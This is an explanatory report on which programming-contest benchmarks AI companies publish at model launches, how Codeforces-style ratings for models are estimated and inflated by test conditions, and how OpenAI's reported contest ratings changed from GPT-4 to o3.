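# Which programming contests AI companies report when they launch a model, and which they leave out

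## How launch tables and programming contests work

When an AI company releases a new language model, it publishes test results. Most come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets readers compare models. Some of the best-known benchmarks come from programming contests, where entrants write short programs within a time limit and a judging system automatically runs each program on hidden tests. The problems are hard, and thousands of people have attempted them, so a company can compare its model's result with a human ranking. Companies have cited contest results in some launches but not others, and they differ in which contests they cite.

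### What a company publishes at launch

A company can publish three kinds of document when it launches a model. The announcement is a press release or a post on the company's blog. It usually contains a launch table, with a row for each benchmark, a column for the new model and often columns for older models and rivals. A model card or system card is a longer technical document on the model's abilities, limits and safety testing. Some companies also write a technical report in the style of a research paper, with details of how they trained the model and ran each test.

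The announcement reaches by far the most readers. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that the public now learns which model leads mostly from press releases and company blogs rather than peer-reviewed papers. They also think it unlikely that companies publish every benchmark they run internally, and they call the published ones a curated subset.

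The company normally tests its own model, so the score is self-reported. It chooses the harness (the software that gives the model tools and a way to submit answers), the number of attempts, and the test-time compute (how much computation the model may use while answering). For the rival columns, it can copy the rivals' published scores or run their models itself. In its *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), ByteDance ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro itself, on the same contest problems as its own model.

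Outside testers also publish results, which the AI companies don't control. In November 2026, Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a leaderboard built on problems from an international school olympiad, showed Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 100%. The reporting gap is the difference between the results that exist, or that a company could easily produce, and the results it publishes. Contest results are easy to produce. Vals AI lists a cost of $6.50 per test for GPT-6 Astra, so a complete run of the leaderboard's 18 problems costs less than $120, even if each problem counts as a separate test.

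### Four ways a result can be missing

When a company reports no result for a contest, the simplest explanation is that it never ran the test, perhaps because it considers the contest irrelevant to its customers or too easy to be worth the trouble. The company may also have run the test and withheld the score. Neither leaves a public trace, so outsiders can seldom tell which happened unless the company or someone inside it later discloses the score.

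A company can also publish a result in the long document but leave it out of the announcement, which readers can check by comparing the two. The long document tends to be the better source because it has room for the test conditions. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* lists five collegiate contests from late 2025 and states that each model had eight independent attempts at every problem, with no tools. Seed 2.0 Pro solved 73.02% of the problems under these conditions. This is a weaker result than solving the same share with one attempt per problem, and a launch table that gave only the percentage would not show the difference.

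Finally, a table may include a contest but leave a rival's cell blank, which can happen for innocent reasons. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, notes that Anthropic publishes a score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, on the day it releases a model, and that the other laboratories largely do not. A comparison built only from release-day figures will therefore have gaps in that row. But a company could also leave out a score that would have made the rival look better. The blank looks the same in both cases, so a reader can check by searching for a score the rival had already published when the table appeared.

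### The contests and what each rewards

Codeforces, a website Mike Mirzayanov founded in 2010, holds frequent online rounds and gives every regular entrant a rating. It sorts the rounds into divisions by rating. Division 4 is for ratings up to 1400, Division 3 up to 1600, Division 2 up to 1900 or sometimes 2100, and Division 1 for 1900 and above. Some rounds combine the top two divisions and are open to everyone.

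Those top two divisions use the site's own points system, as the user djm03178 explains in a guide to the scoring. Each problem starts at a fixed value that falls every minute. In an example from Codeforces, a 500-point problem loses 2 points a minute, so it is worth 260 points at the end of the round. No solution can drop below 30% of the starting value. Each wrong submission loses 50 points in a regular round, according to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report from the chipmaker Nvidia. During the round, programs face only a preliminary set of tests, so a solution that passes can still fail when the full tests run. The system rewards speed and a correct first submission as well as finding the right algorithm.

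In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours and work on ten or more problems. Kattis' *ICPC Training Contest* (2025) follows the official ranking rules, which order teams by the number of problems solved and break ties with a penalty score. The penalty for each solved problem is the time of the correct submission plus 20 minutes for every earlier rejected one. A program that fails a single hidden test earns no credit. Regional contests draw more than 70,000 students a year, and the best teams go on to the World Finals. Codeforces uses a slightly modified form of these rules in its easier divisions.

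The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) stands out for giving partial credit. Each country may send four school students, who have ten hours over two days to solve six tasks worth 100 points each. The organisers divide every task into subtasks, some of which ask only for a restricted or smaller version of the problem. A contestant's best score on each subtask counts. IOI 2025's *Contest Rules* allow 50 submissions per task, at most one a minute until the last 15 minutes. A failed submission uses up time and one of the 50 attempts, but loses no points. The lack of a points penalty suits language models, which can produce many candidate programs quickly.

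AtCoder, a Japanese site, runs two very different kinds of contest. Its algorithm contests resemble Codeforces rounds and come in beginner, regular and grand versions. Its heuristic contests set optimisation problems, such as planning routes or packing shapes, that are too large for anyone to solve perfectly within the limits. Entrants are scored on how good their answers are, and they spend hours, or many days in the longer contests, improving one program, so patient experiment matters a great deal. They can nearly always find a slightly better answer, so a heuristic contest has no practical maximum score, unlike an algorithm contest, where an entrant can solve every problem.

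### LiveCodeBench

Running a model through whole contests takes work, and many companies cite a ready-made benchmark instead. One such benchmark, *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), collects problems from contests on AtCoder, Codeforces and LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems on which a single attempt passes all the tests.

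LiveCodeBench was designed mainly to deal with contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. Every problem carries the date of its contest, so a tester can restrict the score to problems that appeared after the model's training data ends. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023 than on older ones, which suggests that they had been trained on the older ones. A LiveCodeBench score is therefore hard to interpret without the dates of the problems used. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, specifies that its score is an average over eight runs on version 6 of the benchmark, with 454 problems from contests held between August 2024 and May 2025.

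The original set leaned towards easy contests. Of its 511 problems, 267 came from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and only 9 from Codeforces. Jain and colleagues used AtCoder's beginner rounds and Codeforces' two lowest divisions, and dropped problems above a difficulty limit, because models at the time solved too few hard problems for the scores to separate them. Two years later, the best models scored so high that many problems could no longer be used to distinguish between them. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a way to make such problems harder. The resulting set of 91 problems includes 27 difficult originals, and pass@1 on it ranged from 27.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 62.6% for GPT-5.5.

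LiveCodeBench Pro is a separate benchmark from LiveCodeBench, made by a different group. It uses problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI, but not from LeetCode.

### How solved problems become a rating

A Codeforces rating is a number of the Elo type, after the system that chess players use. The site gives each problem a difficulty on the same scale as its contestants' ratings. The chance that a contestant with rating R solves a problem of difficulty d is then

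P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − R)/400))

When Codeforces introduced these difficulty ratings, it illustrated them with rounded probabilities of solving a problem. A contestant whose rating equals the problem's difficulty has a 50% chance, one rated 200 points higher has about a 75% chance, and one rated 400 points higher has about a 90% chance.

A tester estimates a model's rating, R, from the difficulty of each problem and the number of problems the model solved. For any value of R, the formula gives the model's chance of solving each problem, and the sum of these chances is the expected number of solves. This number rises with R, and the estimate is the R at which it equals the actual number of solves. That R also makes the observed successes and failures most probable.

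If a model solves eight of ten problems, all of difficulty 2400, its rating R must correspond to a 0.8 chance of success on each. So 10^((2400 − R)/400) must equal 0.25, which gives R = 2400 + 400 × log10(4), or about 2641. The same steps give the other rows.

| Problems solved out of ten | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2400 |
| 6 | 2470 |
| 7 | 2547 |
| 8 | 2641 |
| 9 | 2782 |
| 10 | no finite value |

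Solving one more problem raises the estimate by 70 points in the middle of the range, but by 140 points between eight and nine, so a model that misses a single problem by chance could look clearly weaker. A model that solves all ten gets no estimate, because no finite R makes the chance of success exactly 1. Adding problems does not fully fix this. With a hundred problems of difficulty 2400, solving 98 gives about 3076, solving 99 gives about 3198, and solving all hundred still gives no finite estimate.

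The same issue arises in reverse when someone rates problems based on who solved them. *Rating the Difficulty of Codeforces Problems* (chenmark and yj12, 2016) gives a difficulty of 1618 to a problem that nine of ten contestants rated 2000 solve. chenmark and yj12 had to pick arbitrary values for problems that everyone solved (0) or no one solved (5000).

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps every estimate finite by adding a prior, an assumption made before the test about which ratings are plausible. In the example, a bell-shaped prior centred on 2400 with a standard deviation of 400 points turns ten solves out of ten into a rating of about 2897. With a standard deviation of 800, the same ten solves give about 3088. The 190-point gap comes entirely from the assumption, so when a model solves everything, its rating depends mostly on the prior.

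Testers need harder problems to check a high rating. At the 3455 rating Google reported for Gemini 3 Deep Think, the formula predicts one failure in about 435 problems of difficulty 2400, so problems at that level give almost no evidence of whether 3455 is right. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), notes a similar problem in the easier Division 2 rounds, where the best models now do so well that ratings from those rounds "may result in statistical outliers".

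### Estimated ratings and live ratings

Codeforces restricts the use of AI in its rounds, so the rating in a launch table is normally an estimate from past problems. Human ratings, by contrast, are updated after each round. *Open Codeforces Rating System* (MikeMirzayanov, 2015) explains that the site takes the geometric mean of the place a contestant took and the place the ratings predicted. It then finds the rating that would have predicted this mean and moves the contestant's rating about halfway towards it. One lucky round therefore has a limited effect, and a high rating usually reflects many rounds.

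Testers can get a comparable rating for a model by simulating whole contests. In *CodeElo*, Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) submit a model's programs to Codeforces for judging after the contest, insert the model into the list of human entrants, and find the rating that would predict its place. They do this separately for each contest and average the results. For most models, the single-contest ratings have a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, and averaging over 54 contests reduces the uncertainty to about 50. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports one model that performed above 2600 in one round and below 1000 in another, where it solved no problems in eight attempts at each.

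Anyone simulating a contest must also decide how to account for time, since a model types instantly and can work on all the problems at once. Quan and colleagues assume that the model submits within the first minute, and apply no time penalty. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng and colleagues estimate that such an assumption adds 200 to 300 points. OpenAI handled time more carefully in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), giving the model, for each problem it solved, the median score of the people who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts.

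The number of attempts matters even more. OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed the full set of tests. A human entrant may also resubmit, but sees only the preliminary results during the round. OpenAI considers this difference small, since the preliminary tests in Division 1 are usually strong and its model seldom needed many tries. But extra attempts can raise a rating considerably. Zheng and colleagues rated OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, at 1793 with one attempt per problem and 2334 with ten. OpenAI's own figure for o4-mini was 2719, with several attempts and access to a terminal, which lets a model compile and test its program before submitting, as a human contestant would. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the terminal explains most of the remaining gap.

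Contests penalize wrong submissions made before the first correct one, but a model that generates several programs at once has no natural order in which to submit them. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the best order with the worst and found that this choice alone could shift a rating by up to 394 points. Repeating the test on the same eight contests moved one model's average by 349 points. The choice of division made a difference of up to 1,122 points, with DeepSeek v3.1 rated 2,070 in Division 2 and 948 in the easier Division 4. Some of that gap may be chance, since they used only two contests from each division, and in *LiveCodeBench Pro* most models did better in the easy divisions than in the hard ones. In both studies, though, the selection of contests affected the results, and a launch table rarely has space to describe it. The published rating of DeepSeek's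 R1 fell from 2,029 in its first report to 1,530 for the same version in a later one.

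## What surveys of published results show

Several groups of researchers have counted the benchmarks in large numbers of launch documents. Others have collected published scores and checked how many come with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. Most of this work covers benchmarks in general, but it includes figures on programming contests. Those figures differ a lot between types of developer.

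### A count of the announcements of 2025

Baack and colleagues recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in their release announcements during 2025. They chose the developers by their models' rank on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, and by whether Stanford's AI Index listed those models as notable. Seven are American or European (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). Of the 139 models released, 35 were closed, 94 were open-weight and 10 were fully open-source, so the overall totals mostly describe models that anyone can download.

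The three researchers read the announcements by hand. According to the card for their public dataset, *benchmarking cultures 25*, a benchmark counted as highlighted only if the announcement named it and gave a score in a main table or figure. They treated different sizes of one model as a single release, but counted variants such as Pro and Flash separately when the developer made separate performance claims for them. They found 231 highlighted benchmarks across the 139 releases, 27 of which highlighted none.

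For each benchmark, the three researchers noted what its creators say it measures and what the developer's announcement presented it as measuring. They sorted the creators' descriptions into 22 categories, such as coding, mathematics and strategic planning. One researcher did the sorting and the other two reviewed it, so they have no figure for how often people sorting independently would have agreed.

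A plain count of highlights would favour whichever benchmarks the most prolific developers happen to use. Baack and colleagues therefore ranked benchmarks by the geometric mean of the number of developers, B, and the number of highlights, H:

popularity = √(B × H)

If one company cites a benchmark in 16 releases, the score is √(1 × 16) = 4. If four companies cite it in four releases each, the total is still 16 but the score is √(4 × 16) = 8. A benchmark therefore scores higher when more companies cite it, though a company with many releases still has more influence on the score than one with few.

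Few benchmarks were in wide use. Of the benchmarks highlighted, 146 (63.2%) were each highlighted by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared with only one model. The most popular, an American mathematics contest for school students called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. HMMT 2025, also a mathematics contest, ranked fifteenth and appeared in 16.0%. So developers were willing to cite contests in 2025, at least in mathematics, where a short final answer is easy to check.

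The 63.2% probably exaggerates how little the benchmarks reported for rival language models overlap. The sample includes models that generate or interpret images, audio and video, so the dataset lists tests that readers wouldn't expect in a coding model's launch table, such as image editing, speech recognition and music genre classification. But even a benchmark near the top of the ranking was missing from more than half of the announcements, so a reader comparing two launches would often find only a few benchmarks in both.

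### LiveCodeBench and the divide between open and closed models

Only three coding benchmarks reached the top 15. LiveCodeBench was the most popular, followed by SWE-bench Verified and Aider Polyglot, which contains programming exercises in several languages.

| Benchmark | All releases | Western developers | Chinese developers | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
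| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Aider Polyglot | 13 | 10 | 20 | 8 | 22 |

*Popularity ranks in 2025, from Baack and colleagues. Rank 1 is the most popular benchmark of any kind.*

LiveCodeBench was the most frequently reported benchmark for open-weight models but ranked fourteenth for closed ones. SWE-bench Verified ranked higher for closed models than for open-weight ones, by a smaller margin. These ranks can't establish whether openness itself explains the difference, because the four Chinese developers release many of their models with open weights, and LiveCodeBench also ranked first among Chinese developers. A Chinese company might report LiveCodeBench because its closest competitors do, regardless of how it licenses its model.

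Developers also disagreed about what LiveCodeBench measures. Only 53.7% of the release documents that cited it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes put it under reasoning, and DeepSeek and Z.ai also used it to illustrate agent-related abilities. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", while Alibaba put it under instructions, "post-training" or simply "text". The problems are the same under every label, and solving them takes both reasoning and coding. But the label indicates what the score is supposed to be evidence for, and anyone who reads only the coding rows of a launch table may miss a contest result listed elsewhere.

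Over the course of 2025, developers highlighted coding benchmarks less often and tests of agents more often. This trend is weak evidence about contests, because Baack and colleagues put SWE-bench Verified in the same coding category as LiveCodeBench, and the decline could come from either.

### How often Codeforces appears

The *benchmarking cultures 25* dataset includes Codeforces, so at least one of the 11 developers put a Codeforces result in a main table or figure in 2025, but Codeforces did not make the top 15 overall. Given how the popularity score works, if Codeforces appeared in more announcements than HMMT 2025, fewer developers must have cited it.

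The dataset lists *CodeElo*, the paper that proposed rating models by simulating whole contests, as the source for Codeforces, but the developers didn't necessarily use its method. Baack and colleagues merged different measures of the same benchmark unless the test itself worked in a fundamentally different way, so a rating, a percentile and a share of problems solved could all count as one Codeforces entry. The entry can show that a developer cited Codeforces, but two developers who cited it may have published results that can't be compared.

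*SLR-Eval* (2026), a paper that introduces a test of software design, gives a more recent count that covers coding in more detail and includes the long documents that Baack and colleagues left out. It surveys announcements, model cards and system cards for flagship and mid-sized general models released by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI between 21 October 2025 and 21 October 2026. It excludes small models, restricted previews and companies' internal benchmarks. Thirty-nine releases reported at least one public coding benchmark, and together they reported 26 different ones.

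| Benchmark | What the model does | Releases (of 39) | Developers (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | completes tasks in a computer terminal | 34 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | resolves issues in software projects | 20 | 6 |
| DeepSWE | builds a described feature in a project | 18 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs real software projects | 16 | 5 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | solves contest problems | 3 | 2 |
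| LiveCodeBench | solves contest problems | 3 | 1 |
| Codeforces | solves contest problems | 3 | 1 |
| IOI 2025 | solves olympiad tasks | 1 | 1 |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | solves contest problems | 1 | 1 |

*The four most reported coding benchmarks and all five that use contest problems, from SLR-Eval.*

The five contest benchmarks appear 11 times in total across the 39 releases, so at least 28 releases had no contest among their coding results, while 34 had Terminal-Bench. All six developers reported Terminal-Bench at least once, but only one reported a Codeforces result. The survey includes model cards and system cards, so the low contest count is not simply the result of companies moving those scores from the announcement to a longer document.

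The survey could have missed some contest results because it recorded only benchmarks that companies reported among their coding results. In 2025, nearly half of the documents citing LiveCodeBench presented it as something other than coding. If companies kept doing this in 2026, the true number of contest results is somewhat higher, but the survey would have to have missed a great many for contests to come close to Terminal-Bench's count.

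The two surveys also cover different developers, so comparing them directly does not show how reporting changed over time. LiveCodeBench was the third most popular benchmark of any kind in the first survey and appeared in only 3 of 39 releases in the second. However, it owed much of its popularity to Chinese developers, and the second survey includes only one Chinese company, DeepSeek, leaving out Alibaba, Baidu and Z.ai. The closest comparison is with the closed models of 2025, for which LiveCodeBench had already fallen well behind SWE-bench Verified. Contest results were therefore already unusual in the launches of closed models before the autumn of 2026.

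### Who writes the benchmarks

The benchmarks in launch tables increasingly come from the AI industry, whereas people with no stake in language models set the problems for programming contests, and the organisers publish the rules in advance. Baack and colleagues found that 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors were affiliated with industry and 39.0% with academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. Among the benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, industry's share was 52.3% overall and 64.5% for those published in 2025.

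These percentages are based on the number of authors, so a benchmark with hundreds of contributors affects them far more than one with five. They also cover contests poorly. The dataset lists no paper for AIME 2025, for example, so the people who set its problems are not counted, even though it was the most popular benchmark of the year.

For 36 of the 231 benchmarks, the developer that tested its model had also written the benchmark, alone or with others. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. More than half of the 36 date from 2025. A company may have good reasons to write a test, since it knows which tasks its customers care about and which existing tests no longer distinguish between models. But it also decides what counts as success before it publishes its own score, which it can't do with a Codeforces round.

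Tests based on software projects are also harder to build without errors. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including ones that companies used in five launches of 2026. The agent reported a major flaw in 25.7% of the tasks, such as instructions that omit something the grader requires, or a grader that rejects correct solutions. The rate was 14.1% for coding benchmarks and 20.6% for agent and tool-use benchmarks. Removing the flawed tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some models' rankings.

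The agent also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared its findings on Terminal-Bench 2 with 21 problems that the benchmark's maintainers had independently decided to fix. The agent had found 14 of them. Of its 24 findings, 10 had no clear match on the maintainers' list, although some of these may be real flaws that the maintainers missed. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the maintainers' repairs confirm that the benchmark had faults. Mistakes in a contest problem are more likely to be noticed during the round, when thousands of people try to solve it and have a reason to complain.

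Companies may still report results on a benchmark after errors in it become known. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the mentions of the benchmark that Baack and colleagues counted came after this criticism.

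### How many scores anyone else has checked

Self-reported contest scores would be less of a concern if outsiders regularly repeated the tests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They gathered these results, which come from 30 organisations, from testing software, public leaderboards and volunteers' contributions. Much of the work was matching names, since a model may be listed as "gpt-4" in one source and "OpenAI GPT-4" in another, and a score labelled "MATH" may cover the whole benchmark or only part of it.

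Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. That party is not always the model's developer, and with thousands of models in the database, many of these scores probably come from a single outside leaderboard. Still, a reader who wants a second measurement will rarely find one. Scores that only the developer had reported were most common for agentic benchmarks (15.1%) and general ones (12.5%), and least common for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The agentic benchmarks that fill companies' coding tables are therefore less likely to have been repeated by outsiders.

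Reuel and colleagues checked whether results differed by more than 5% when more than one party had reported a score. They found such a difference in 7.2% of all pairs with more than one report, and in 94 (51.9%) of the 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric. The first percentage is much lower, possibly because many of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one report (1.8% of all pairs) have no two scores on the same metric to compare. The second is more useful to someone who has found two scores that ought to agree, but it rests on a small group of models and benchmarks that several organisations chose to test.

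A difference above 5% also doesn't necessarily mean that either party did anything wrong. The threshold is the same for every benchmark and doesn't account for chance. On a test with 30 questions, two more correct answers raise the score by 6.7 percentage points, and the same model can easily vary that much between runs. Contest benchmarks are often this small (an IOI has six tasks and an ICPC final about a dozen), so two honest measurements of a contest score could often differ by more than 5%.

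### Missing test settings

Reuel and colleagues also checked whether each record contained the minimum information needed to rerun a test. They required the maximum output length and the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. For agentic benchmarks, they also required a description of the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on each run. They flagged any result that lacked a required item.

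Of 50,461 results, each covering one model on one benchmark with one metric, 48,698 (96.5%) were flagged. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No result on an agentic benchmark included the evaluation plan or the limits.

One comparison covered 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an outside tester had published a score. The outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained 0.0%. Both groups were describing the same models on the same benchmarks, so the gap can't come from developers choosing tests that are harder to document.

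Still, the score of exactly zero across 180 pairs may partly reflect how the database was compiled. A setting can be missing because the tester never published it or because nobody copied it into the record. Companies sometimes explain their methods in prose, as ByteDance did for Seed 2.0. The audit shows that the settings are nearly always absent from the structured records people use to compare models, but it doesn't prove that developers never disclose them.

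The checklist is also too short for programming contests. It doesn't require the number of attempts, which can change a Codeforces rating by hundreds of points. A company could therefore report every basic setting on the list and still omit the one that most affects the result.

In the audit by Reuel and colleagues, the median benchmark's documentation had 3 of the 28 items of information they looked for (10.7%). Many of those items come from descriptive cards, and they had found a matching card for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The low median therefore partly reflects cards missing from their collection, which makes it a less reliable measure of how well the original papers describe the tests.

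### What an empty cell means in a survey

Surveys of this kind start from published scores, so they can't show whether a company skipped a test or withheld the result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), which compares Indian models with the leading international ones, has this limitation. The Indian models have their best results on two older tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and MATH-500 (mathematics), but GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported score on either. Several leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU, so the paper treats many of these missing scores as deliberate omissions rather than signs of weakness. It also lists cost, strategy and how a company wants to position its model as possible reasons for leaving out a benchmark.

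Saturation may explain why companies leave out MMLU, but they don't always drop a saturated benchmark. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% in December 2025 to 97% in September 2026, according to *SLR-Eval*, and 16 of the 39 releases in that survey still reported it. Counting unreported scores doesn't show why companies left them out. A company's reporting history is more informative, especially when it has published the same contest measure for several models in a row and then stopped.

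## OpenAI's Codeforces ratings, from GPT-4 to o3

OpenAI published Codeforces ratings for its leading models from March 2023 until the summer of 2025, and then launched GPT-5 without one. OpenAI (2025) has since updated its announcement of o3 and o4-mini to say that ChatGPT no longer offers either model. The old ratings show little about what AI can do today, but they show what OpenAI chose to publish and when.

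### GPT-4's rating of 392

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists GPT-4's results on exams that people normally take. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the 90th percentile, and 710 out of 800 on the reading and writing part of the SAT, around the 93rd. Its Codeforces rating in the same table was 392, below the 5th percentile, compared with 260 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also solved 31 of 41 easy LeetCode problems but only 3 of 45 hard ones.

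OpenAI based the rating on ten contests, with ten attempts at each problem. GPT-4 solved nothing in about half of the simulations, which lowered the average. OpenAI therefore once published a very poor contest result prominently. This may have done it little harm, because most results in the table were favorable and Codeforces was not the only poor one. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150, lower than GPT-3.5.

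Critics at the time worried more about GPT-4's good scores than about its low Codeforces rating. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) objects that outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's exam tests without the data, and cites evidence from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on material from its training. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) supports this concern for Codeforces. Among 6,738 problems from before GPT-4's training cutoff, the model did better on those that appeared more often on the code-sharing site GitHub, even after allowing for difficulty. Each extra unit of GitHub presence was associated with 4.5% higher odds of success. The study found no such link among 1,378 later problems. Contamination of this kind raises a rating, so it can't explain why GPT-4's was so low.

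### The ratings of o1 and o3

In September 2024, OpenAI moved its Codeforces result from one row of a long table to the first sentence of an announcement. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It reported a rating of 1673 for o1, in the 89th percentile, and 808 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model until then. OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem.

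Three months later OpenAI previewed o3 in a livestream and gave its rating as 2727. Willison (2024), a programmer who kept live notes that day, inferred from the livestream's title, "Early evals for OpenAI o3", that nobody outside OpenAI would get to try the model yet. Mindplex's *OpenAI o3* equated the rating with 175th place in the world and noted that all the testing had been done in private.

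OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, together with the smaller o4-mini, and claimed a new best result on Codeforces. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI roles out o3, o4-Mini and Codex CLI*, the chart showed ratings of 2706 for o3 and 2719 for o4-mini. Buntz (2025) gave the results as a percentile in the headline *OpenAI releases o3, a model that tops 99% of human competitors*. The footnotes to the announcement explain how OpenAI ran several other tests, but not Codeforces, so the conditions for o4-mini in the table below come from Zheng and colleagues.

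More ratings came with o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more computation on each answer. The news article *OpenAI debuts o3-pro* lists results for a single attempt at each problem.

| Date | Model | Rating | Percentile | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 392 | below 5th | ten attempts per problem |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | ten submissions |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | ten submissions |
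| September 2024 | o1 | 1673 | 89th | ten submissions |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 2727 | | explained only in February 2025 |
| February 2025 | o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8th | ten submissions, picked from 1,162 programs; could run code |
| April 2025 | o3 | 2706 | | high reasoning effort |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 2719 | | high reasoning effort, several attempts, terminal |
| June 2025 | o3 | 2517 | | medium reasoning effort, one attempt |
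| June 2025 | o3-pro | 2748 | | one attempt |

OpenAI's o3 has four Codeforces ratings. The first three are within 21 points of each other, a difference that chance or a slightly different version of the model could easily produce. The fourth is about 200 points lower, and a reader who compared it with another company's best-case figure would underestimate o3.

The rating of o1 also changed, from 1673 in September 2024 to 1891 in the chart that OpenAI showed in December and again in April. Codeforces users noticed within hours, in the comments under a post by Qingyu. They guessed that OpenAI had switched to a version that thinks for longer or one with extra training on contests, but nobody could confirm it.

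### How OpenAI simulated the contests

OpenAI published its method in February 2025, in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. The test used twelve contests held between 23 December 2023 and 30 August 2024, all after o3's training data ends. OpenAI calls them Division 1 contests, though eight of the twelve start with a problem of difficulty 800 or 900, as rounds open to a wider range of competitors do. OpenAI left out one contest because one of its problems required the program to interact with the judge, which made grading inconvenient.

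o3 wrote 1,162 programs for each problem, and a learned scoring function ranked them and chose ten to submit. o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems, or about 72%. The best human contestants solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

The paper also lists how many of the 1,162 programs were correct for each problem, which shows how much the ranking contributed. On one problem of difficulty 2300, only six programs were correct. Ten programs picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the scoring function ranked a correct one first. For 11 of the 73 solved problems, ten random picks would more likely than not have missed every correct program. The 2724 rating therefore applies to o3 together with a system that generates and ranks over a thousand answers, and the model would perform worse if asked only once.

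OpenAI estimated o3's rating from its place in each contest rather than from the difficulty of the problems. Each human entrant counts as an opponent that o3 either beat or lost to. The estimate is the rating that makes these wins and losses most probable under the Elo formula, with an adjustment so that large contests don't outweigh small ones. OpenAI tested the method on human contestants and found that it reproduced their known ratings.

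### The hand-built strategy for the IOI

In 2024 OpenAI entered a contest for real. With the permission of the organisers, a system called o1-ioi attempted that year's IOI under the same rules as the contestants. OpenAI had started from o1 and trained it further on hard programming problems, especially in the language C++. Its engineers then designed a procedure for choosing what to submit:

1. They split each problem into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each one.
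2. The model wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. The system kept 256 inputs that at least 75% of the checkers accepted.
3. It ran the candidate programs on these inputs and grouped those whose outputs agreed on every one.
4. It scored each program with a learned scoring function and with its errors on the generated tests and on the public examples. A group's score was the average over its programs, minus a penalty for each one already submitted. OpenAI tuned the weights by simulating earlier olympiads.
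5. It submitted the top program from the top group, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest down, until it had solved the subtask or used up its submissions.

Grouping helps because correct programs must all give the same answers, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways. Solving an easy subtask also helped with a harder one that contained it, because the system could discard any program whose answers differed from the accepted solution's.

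This procedure was worth 57 points at the IOI, where the maximum is 600 and a gold medal required about 360.

| System | Submissions per problem | How the submissions were chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | at random | 156 (average) |
| o1-ioi | 50 | hand-built strategy | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | no selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | the 50 with the most computation, out of 1,024 | 395.64 |

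The official result was 213, which put o1-ioi in the 49th percentile. It would have scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold, if the rules had allowed 10,000 submissions per problem. OpenAI reported both numbers in the September announcement. With that many submissions, the contest's judge picks out the correct program, which is often the hardest part for a contestant. The higher score shows that o1-ioi could produce good solutions, but it is far from equivalent to a gold medal.

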